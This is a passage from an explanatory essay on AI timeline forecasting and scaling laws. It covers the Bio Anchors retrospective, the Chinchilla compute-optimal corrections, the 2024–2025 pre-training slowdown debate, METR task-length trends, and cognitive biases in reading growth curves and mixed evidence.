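Alexander returned to the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close to the data, but she had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate was about 200 percent.

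Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source, the AlexNet comparison, implied improvement of about 68 percent a year, which she lowered. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the source for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that methods improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, than on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

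Alexander puts the expected growth in effective compute, which combines raw compute with better algorithms, at 3.6 times a year and the actual growth at 10.7 times. The medium-horizon anchor needs about 10^11 times GPT-3's compute. Reaching that takes about 20 years at the expected rate and a little under 11 at the actual rate, which moves the date from 2040 to 2031. The 3.6 looks high, since Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. It may include the faster growth in spending that she expected before then.

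Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which had extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. The model's median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander found this encouraging because it matched what people in the field had come to expect by 2026, but that agreement doesn't show the forecast is correct. Nobody has built transformative AI, so the score tests only the trends, not the anchors. The faster rate is also a problem for the original model, because growth of 200 percent a year would reach the thousandfold limit on the medium-horizon anchor in just over six years.

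Yudkowsky's objection has partly held up so far. Alexander notes that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning by 2026, so compute remained a useful measure. But Yudkowsky was right that the report's dates were probably too late. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider likely.

### How far the report shaped Open Philanthropy

The report's influence was also disputed. In a later online exchange, Yudkowsky said that sponsoring and citing the report reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, more than on Cotra, and that his criticism had almost no effect on the foundation. Others replied that the report never claimed much confidence, that many people around the foundation had expected advanced AI even later, and that within two years Cotra had moved her forecast earlier.

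Documents from the time partly support both sides. When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to spread its conclusions widely because they did not yet represent the foundation's "institutional view". A year later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative and said that his own best guesses were similar. The report clearly mattered to the person in charge, but these documents don't show how much it changed his mind or the foundation's grants.

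Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, said in the same exchange that he had replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if one framework can give either 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the parameters. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that they still played a central part.

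### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, whose model is based on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the model forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, using the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. This provides the empirical link between compute and ability that Yudkowsky found missing, but only if the trend in task length continues and success on test tasks carries over to real work.

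Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. They had also compared events with their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A later update reported slightly shorter timelines.

Automating coding is a narrower milestone than the transformative AI that Cotra forecast. But Kokotajlo's median estimate was that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would follow in about one year. Lifland's median estimate was about two years.

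## How the scaling trends have held since 2020

Someone who trusted the scaling curve in 2020 could have believed any of three claims. The narrowest is that a language model's loss keeps falling as developers use more compute for pre-training, the stage when the model learns to predict text. A stronger claim is that the extra compute stays worth its price. The broadest is that AI systems as a whole keep getting more capable. Forecasts like Cotra's depend on something like all three, but the evidence differs for each.

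### Chinchilla

The first serious correction to the 2020 results concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways.

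One way was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and note which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

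N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The A term is the loss from the model being too small, and the B term is the loss from training on too little text.

All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in the 2020 paper. With a hundred times the compute, a laboratory following the 2022 result would make its model about 10 times as large and train it on 10 times as much text. Under the 2020 advice, the model would be 29 times as large but trained on only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 result became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

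To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher, with the same amount of compute.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 70.2% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
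| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 52.8% | 67.0% |

Chinchilla also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score was higher than the 63.4 percent that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's results were published.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, and because it was trained on four times as much text, that text was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable runs at this scale. But Gopher used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute and still scored below GPT-3 on three of the four tests in the table, though by only 0.1 points on Winogrande. That is hard to explain if making models larger on the same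 300 billion tokens was the right plan.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each step and usually shrinks the changes towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so short runs stopped before the changes had shrunk and looked worse than they should have.

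This was only a small part of the answer. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 training runs to reproduce the 2020 result, then corrected the method one step at a time. They started from the original exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for the compute that small models waste when they process too much text in each step.

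| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no such schedule | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out undercounts compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest, so small models seemed to need far less compute than they did. The warm-up is a period at the start of training when changes to the parameters are kept small. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best training length for some small models.

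Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer by simulation. They used the 2022 formula to generate loss curves for 20 hypothetical models in the 2020 size range, left the embeddings out of the parameter count as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and fitted a power law. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. The 2020 team would therefore have measured about 0.73 even if equal growth had been correct.

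The embeddings and the final layer matter little in a very large model, so the error was caused by measuring small models and extrapolating. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the best model size, but its exponent was badly wrong for larger models. A close fit is therefore not enough reason to trust an extrapolation.

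### Later checks on the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 paper also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the 2022 paper's graphs, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported one exponent as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published numbers made the fit worse. Correcting the formula lowered the implied ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

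The corrected formula implies that, without the 2020 mistake, GPT-3 could have reached the same loss with roughly 60 percent of its compute. Following the 2020 recipe exactly would have wasted even more. The recipe, as stated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), would have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 510 billion parameters on only 100 billion tokens. A well-balanced model could match that model's loss with less than a fifth of the compute.

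Other checks have mostly supported the 20-to-1 rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the rule came out the same whichever count they used. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now train many models on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

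The formula fits less well at the extremes. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that it treats the effects of model size and amount of text as independent, when increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. On Meta's own set of runs, its predictions for the largest models were off by about 5 percent, and adding one more exponent cut the error to 0.7 percent. On a second, larger set, the improvement at the largest scale was negligible. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100, so the 20-to-1 rule is less certain there than its record at small scale suggests.

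### Does the loss keep falling?

The general claim that loss falls smoothly and predictably with compute still holds after these corrections. OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's loss is the best single test at large scale. At smaller scale, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used runs of up to 4 billion parameters to predict the losses of 24 larger models, with an average error of about 1 percent.

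Some evidence also suggests that the trends are hard to extrapolate. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that when the training text is of mixed quality, the usual power law fitted to small models overestimates how well large ones perform. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable.

The 2020 law for compute and the 2022 formula predict falls in loss of different sizes, because only the 2022 formula has a floor. The table extends both from GPT-3's compute and, for the 2022 formula, assumes that compute is divided optimally between model size and amount of text. The formulas were fitted using different text and tokens, so only the falls within each column are comparable.

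| Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | 2020 compute law | Corrected 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 nats | 1.99 nats |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.87 |

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 law predicts that loss falls by about 0.5 nats, and the 2022 formula predicts about 0.12. If the newer formula is right, anyone who extended the 2020 line would have overestimated the fall about fourfold. Kaplan and colleagues would not have made this mistake, because they had warned that their law would fail at about three times GPT-3's compute.

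The floor is also uncertain. Correcting the fitting error moved it from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, a change about as large as all the remaining improvement in the table. A 5 percent error in predicted loss, like the one Videau and colleagues found, is 0.1 nats at this level, which is more than a tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss. The public experiments can't settle the question, because nearly all of them are smaller than GPT-3. The largest run that Videau and colleagues used for fitting took about an eightieth of GPT-3's compute, and companies rarely publish the losses of their biggest models.

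A small fall in loss can still accompany a large gain in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was less than 0.03 nats below Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain may have come from other changes to the model. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that a model's loss predicted its scores on later tasks equally well whether it had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. The link between loss and ability that Finnveden had to assume in 2020 has held up fairly well, at least for small models trained in similar ways.

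### The slowdown debate of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was looking for the next thing. He also said pre-training was running out of data. By the 2022 estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need over 200 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training compute.

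Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it premature to declare scaling dead. A company might hold back a larger model because the training run had technical problems, because the model was barely better than GPT-4, or because it needed more fine-tuning, and outsiders couldn't tell which. But they thought "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4, because models of its class already used most of the easily obtained text. They also pointed out that Sutskever had reason to promote scaling when OpenAI needed money, and to play it down once he ran a company that had much less of it. His incentives don't make him wrong, but they are a good reason to look at what the companies built.

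OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By outside estimates, it used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. At launch it cost 15 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and 10 times as much per output token, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The model seems to have been a commercial disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

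GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive GPT models. OpenAI had instead taken a smaller model and put more compute into post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

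None of this means that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend. Researchers had found other ways to improve a model that took much less compute. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two strong Chinese models of 2025, had used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

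The claim that more compute remains worth buying therefore has to be judged against the alternatives. In 2020 the main alternative to a larger model was a similar model with a cleverer design, and Kaplan and colleagues had shown that design mattered little. By 2025 the alternative was a different kind of training, which for a time gave better results than a larger model. Branwen anticipated part of this in 2022, when he predicted that parameter counts would stop growing because of the Chinchilla result, with PaLM's 540 billion as the high point for ordinary Transformers, though he insisted that the scaling curves had not bent.

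The philosopher Toby Ord has made the argument from cost in a series of essays on AI and compute, and in a 2026 discussion of them he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The table above shows why cost is a problem. If GPT-3's compute cost $5 million, a thousand times as much compute at the same price would cost $5 billion and lower the loss by about 0.12 nats. Cheaper chips and better methods lower that cost, but they don't change the shape of the curve.

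Sales are the main evidence on the other side. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers evidently want what the compute produces. But revenue growth doesn't show that the company is profitable, and Amodei guessed that the growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

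### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first well-known model of the new kind. Developers take a model already trained to predict text and have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. The resulting model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so developers can also use more compute to answer each question, which is called inference scaling.

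The gains were uneven at first. Narayanan and colleagues reported large improvements from o1 in mathematics, physics and law-school entrance tests, smaller ones in biology, and almost none in English. They also studied a simpler way of using more compute on a question, in which a model generates solutions until a checker accepts one. If the checker was slightly unreliable, performance on some coding tasks peaked after about ten attempts and then fell, because the wrong answers it accepted began to outnumber the extra correct ones.

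Amodei told Patel that he still held the view he set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever techniques matter little and that only a few things count: the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He said that pre-training still brings gains and that reinforcement learning follows the same pattern. Other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose linearly with the logarithm of training time, and he said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks.

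Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because the 2020 laws were persuasive largely because anyone could repeat the measurements. Amodei's list is also broad enough to fit almost any success. If continued progress requires a new training objective, a supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis can count that as the missing idea. The doubts about pure text prediction in the GPT-3 paper were a better guide here than the strong hypothesis.

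Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough measure of the overall effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, OpenAI's o1 about 143, o3 147, and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of 167. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

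Overall capability has therefore kept rising at a steady rate, even while pre-training seemed to falter. But the 6-point figure probably understates what pre-training alone could have achieved, since companies put their best effort into reasoning models after 2024. The history fits Branwen's picture of progress as a series of S-curves. Someone who extrapolated the trend would have been right about overall capability, but the 2020 loss curve gave no indication that reinforcement learning would sustain the growth.

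The best-known critics mostly dispute where the trend leads. In September 2026 LeCun was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The same month, Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported that Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A rising index can't refute either view, because it averages only the tests people have thought to write. Some newer tests support the critics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts, and reports that they struggle to learn from experience. But Marcus's 2022 headline claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was about the trend itself, and progress since then has contradicted it.

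### METR's task-length curve

Forecasters now use a curve from METR much as they used the loss curve in 2020. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses METR's measurements. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, not that it can work alone for an hour.

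The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes its logarithm before fitting a trend, so that steady doubling becomes a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, and Anthropic later reported about 12 hours for its Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Estimates of the doubling time vary a great deal with the period and the version of the test:

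| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, 2019 onwards | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Redwood Research, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Redwood Research, first part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80 percent horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

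After two years, the fastest rate gives a horizon about 27 times as long as the slowest. The differences partly reflect how much weight an estimate gives to the newest models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that the faster growth of 2025 could be a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the older rate. GPT-5 led the post's author to expect slower progress than they had predicted at the start of that year. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

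METR's current tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and the estimate depends mostly on the few longest tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can tell from this curve whether progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing.

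METR's curve is closer than loss to what forecasters care about, because it measures work that somebody might pay for. But it's weaker evidence in that it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The 2020 experimenters changed one factor at a time and plotted loss against compute, so they could estimate the effect of adding more. METR plots horizons against release dates, and each point combines more compute, better methods and new kinds of training. Extending that line means assuming that companies will keep advancing all three together at about the same rate as before.

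## Why smooth trends persuaded some people more than demonstrations

Branwen and Amodei had been watching scaling trends for years before GPT-3 existed, while the forum reader whose timeline shortened by 30 years had been reading GPT-3's stories. Unlike a story, a loss curve can be used to predict the loss of models nobody has built and to estimate what the next one will cost. Those predictions can be proven wrong, and it is hard to make a curve look better by picking favourable cases. These are good reasons to believe that loss will keep falling, but much weaker reasons to expect general intelligence. Curves may also appeal to people trained in physics or forecasting, though there is little evidence for this.

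### Evidence about models that nobody has built

To predict from a GPT-3 story what a model a hundred times larger would write, a reader has to compare it with a story by GPT-2 and guess how the improvement will continue. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a model's loss from its training compute alone. Anyone who read their paper in January 2020 could have roughly estimated the loss of a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

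The scaling law would have been wrong if the returns from scale had stopped at the size of GPT-2. But nobody had said in advance what kind of story by GPT-3 would count as a failure, so the stories, good or bad, didn't settle the disagreement between enthusiasts and sceptics.

Experts who judge the future from present systems can also be badly wrong. Irpan recalls that Rémi Coulom, a leading developer of Go programs, predicted that superhuman play was about ten years away, one year before the first signs that it was possible. Extending a trend would not have improved his forecast, because trends are a guide to future systems only while the method behind them keeps working, and AlphaGo needed a different method from earlier programs.

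The 2020 forecast also covered only the loss. Most people cared about new abilities, and there was no forecast of those that GPT-3 could have contradicted.

### How much an impressive sample is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weak model writes something impressive in 2 percent of its attempts and a strong model does so in 50 percent. A reader who thinks a model is equally likely to be weak or strong sees one random sample from it, and the sample is impressive. A strong model is 25 times as likely to produce such a sample, so the reader should now be 96 percent sure that the model is strong.

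If a user generates many samples and posts the best one, the reader learns only that at least one attempt succeeded. With n attempts, the chance of this is 1 − 0.98^n for the weak model and 1 − 0.5^n for the strong one.

| Attempts behind the posted sample | Weak model has a success | Strong model has a success | Odds in favour of "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% | 10 to 1 |
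| 10 | 18.3% | 99.9% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 33.2% | almost 100% | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | 86.7% | almost 100% | 1.15 to 1 |

An impressive sample chosen as the best of a hundred raises the same reader's probability that the model is strong from 50 percent to about 54. People who post samples rarely report how many they discarded. If the reader thinks a post is equally likely to show a random sample or the best of a hundred, an impressive sample favours "strong" by only about 1.7 to 1.

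Collections of blunders are even weaker evidence. One random failure favours the hypothesis that the model is weak by only about 2 to 1, since a strong model would also fail half the time. The worst of a hundred attempts favours neither hypothesis, because a weak model and a strong one are both practically certain to fail at least once.

Demonstrations can mislead when people publish only the best outputs, but a careful demonstration can avoid this. If someone publishes ten random samples and five are impressive, the odds that the model is strong are more than 300,000 to 1, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI came close to this standard when it released random GPT-3 samples and used a script to choose the articles for its news test.

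A loss curve is harder to cherry-pick than a demonstration. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, so nobody could train a hundred of them and show the best. Brown and colleagues also put all eight of their models on one graph, where a missing size would have been obvious. But a curve gives readers much less protection against hand-picked methods. Researchers still choose what to count and how hard to tune, and the OpenAI and Baidu teams both made choices that straightened their lines.

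### From lower loss to general ability

GPT-3's loss came out close to what the January formula predicted, which supports the claim that loss will keep falling. To conclude that general ability will follow, one must also believe that falling loss brings it at a scale somebody can afford. Nostalgebraist accepted that loss would fall but doubted this second claim.

In another invented example, two people both give a 50 percent chance that loss will keep falling over the next few orders of magnitude. They disagree about the extra premise that falling loss brings general ability, to which the optimist gives a 40 percent chance and the doubter 5 percent. They treat the two premises as independent and multiply them, so the optimist gets 20 percent and the doubter 2.5 percent.

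They then see two pieces of evidence. The first is a correct prediction of a model's loss, which is three times as likely if loss will keep falling as if it won't. The second is an unexpected ability shown in unselected samples, which is six times as likely if falling loss brings general ability as if it doesn't.

| Evidence seen | Optimist's chance of general ability | Doubter's chance |
|---|---|---|
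| None | 20% | 2.5% |
| Loss prediction confirmed | 30% | 3.8% |
| Demonstration | 40% | 12% |
| Both | 60% | 18% |

The confirmed prediction raises the optimist's estimate by ten points and the doubter's by little more than one. Even if the doubter became certain that loss would keep falling, their estimate would reach only 5 percent. The doubter is unsure whether lower loss makes models more capable, and only something like a demonstration is evidence of that.

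The best argument for treating GPT-3's output as evidence is that its few-shot learning, arithmetic and working code showed that a lower loss had brought new abilities, which no loss curve could have shown by itself. Branwen had faith in the curve, but he also needed to see GPT-3's abilities before the argument from prediction convinced him. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that the most important fact one could publish about the atomic bomb was that it existed. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer".

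But the factor of six is generous. One new ability is far from general ability, and if the demonstration was the best of a hundred attempts, the factor might be nearer the 1.15 of the earlier example, which would move the doubter from 2.5 percent to 2.9 percent. A demonstration also doesn't show whether scaling up further will produce another new ability, so the optimist needs the curve as well.

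### A forecast that comes with a price

Laboratories can buy compute, so a curve of loss against compute helps them plan. In a 2023 discussion with Midha, Amodei said the biggest factor in coming progress was increased spending. The most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and he expected several companies to train models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and several billion or perhaps $10 billion in 2025.

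Amodei also used the scaling laws to estimate what larger models would cost to run, which he could not have done from a sample of GPT-3's poetry. Under the 2022 rule, a model's size grows much more slowly than its training compute, and he expected faster hardware to offset most of the increase in running costs.

Branwen quotes Sutskever as saying that most of the ideas behind deep learning already existed, and that once data and compute were available, the field still lacked the "conviction" that they would work together. A fitted curve can give some of that conviction to a person who has to approve buying the computers.

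Scaling curves came with instructions for achieving the results they forecast, which helps to explain why they persuaded people who were building models or raising money for them. Instructions make a forecast more attractive even if it is inaccurate. Amodei's budgets bought a predictable fall in loss, measured in nats, but what customers would pay for that fall was a separate guess.

### Physicists and forecasters

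Branwen remarks that the predictability of scaling makes it "more like statistics than AI". This may well have appealed to people used to fitting laws to measurements, such as physicists. Midha pointed out that four of Anthropic's first seven cofounders had backgrounds in physics.

Amodei's own explanation, which did not involve curves, was that talented generalists often outperform people with long experience in a young, fast-moving field, and that physics was one place to find them. He added that prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage, which suggests that physicists may have accepted scaling easily because they had not spent ten years designing clever alternatives. The cofounders also mostly knew each other from OpenAI, so they are closer to one case than to four independent ones. Nobody seems to have counted the physicists who looked at the same graphs and were not persuaded.

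Mathematical training alone doesn't seem to help people read graphs much better. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 students in Lithuania graphs of invented epidemic data and asked them to read and extend the curves. Computer science students did no better than foreign language students. Both groups improved after a short lesson, but the computer science students improved more.

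The evidence about forecasters is somewhat better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which people predicted future scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on the MMLU exam questions. Progress was faster than the forecasters expected, but AI experts underestimated it by even more. Forecasting habits may therefore have helped, although the forecasters also put too little trust in a steep trend.

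### How people misjudge growth

Most people underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by eye. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a protocol for a systematic review, quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of this bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". It adds that even people with an advanced education in mathematics show the bias.

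In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average answers lay almost on a straight line. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

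Expecting each increase to match the last would distort the view of someone who followed AI one release at a time. Suppose three successive models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Someone who adds the last increase again expects the next model to use 190 units, while someone who multiplies by 10 again expects 1,000. A person looking at a graph with logarithmic axes is more likely to multiply.

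The way growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described growth to one group as a rate and to another as a doubling time, and the bias was much smaller with doubling times. OpenAI presented its compute trend as a doubling time, and METR presents its task lengths the same way. Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In one experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 percent of the people given growth rates and 91 percent of those given doubling times thought that others would underestimate the number of cases, and then showed the bias themselves.

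The bias is relevant to compute and to METR's time horizons, which have grown by roughly constant factors for years at a time. It does not explain doubt about the loss curve, because loss does not grow exponentially.

### Why expecting a trend to bend is often sensible

Psychologists have a separate name, trend damping, for the habit of forecasting less change than a trend implies. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for it. People might start from the last value and adjust too little, drift towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment, or have learned from experience that growth usually slows down.

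In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, which produced 793 datasets, participants saw 50 past sales figures and predicted the next eight. The curves varied in steepness and random noise. People overshot curves that were shallow or already flattening, which rules out the explanation that they adjust too little, because that should make forecasts fall short of every trend. In a later experiment, each person forecast only one series, so they had no others to average, and the damping remained. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people already have a sense of how fast things normally grow and pull their forecasts towards it.

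The expectation that a smooth trend will bend is often right. Populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies tend to follow S-curves. Statisticians who compared forecasting methods on 1,001 real series found that longer-range forecasts were more accurate when the trend was damped, meaning that it flattened over time. A later comparison on 3,003 series gave the same result. So a researcher who in 2019 expected the scaling curves to bend was applying a good general rule, but it failed in this case.

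In several experiments, people damped noisy trends more than clean ones, and statistical comparisons suggest that they should. This may be the best reason to find a smooth curve especially persuasive. The loss of language models followed a line with very little scatter, while scores on individual benchmarks jumped about. A careful forecaster should therefore extend the loss curve further than the scores, even though the scores are closer to what matters.

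The findings also fit the loss curve less neatly because it is already flattening when drawn on ordinary axes, and people's forecasts tend to overshoot flattening curves. If that result carries over to falling curves, an untrained reader would expect loss to drop further than the law predicts. Damping therefore explains doubts about the growth of compute, such as Pesenti's, better than it explains the belief that loss had stopped responding to scale.

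### Reading mixed results in line with prior belief

The GPT-3 paper reported a record score on TriviaQA and a score at chance on WiC, so both sides could cite it. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on how people read such mixed evidence, and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe it in detail and repeat it.

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. The students rated everything on scales from −8 to 8.

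| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted the pro-deterrence study seemed | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| How much more convincing it seemed | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both groups read the same material, and each said it had become more convinced of what it already thought. Many people have cited this as proof that mixed evidence makes opponents disagree more.

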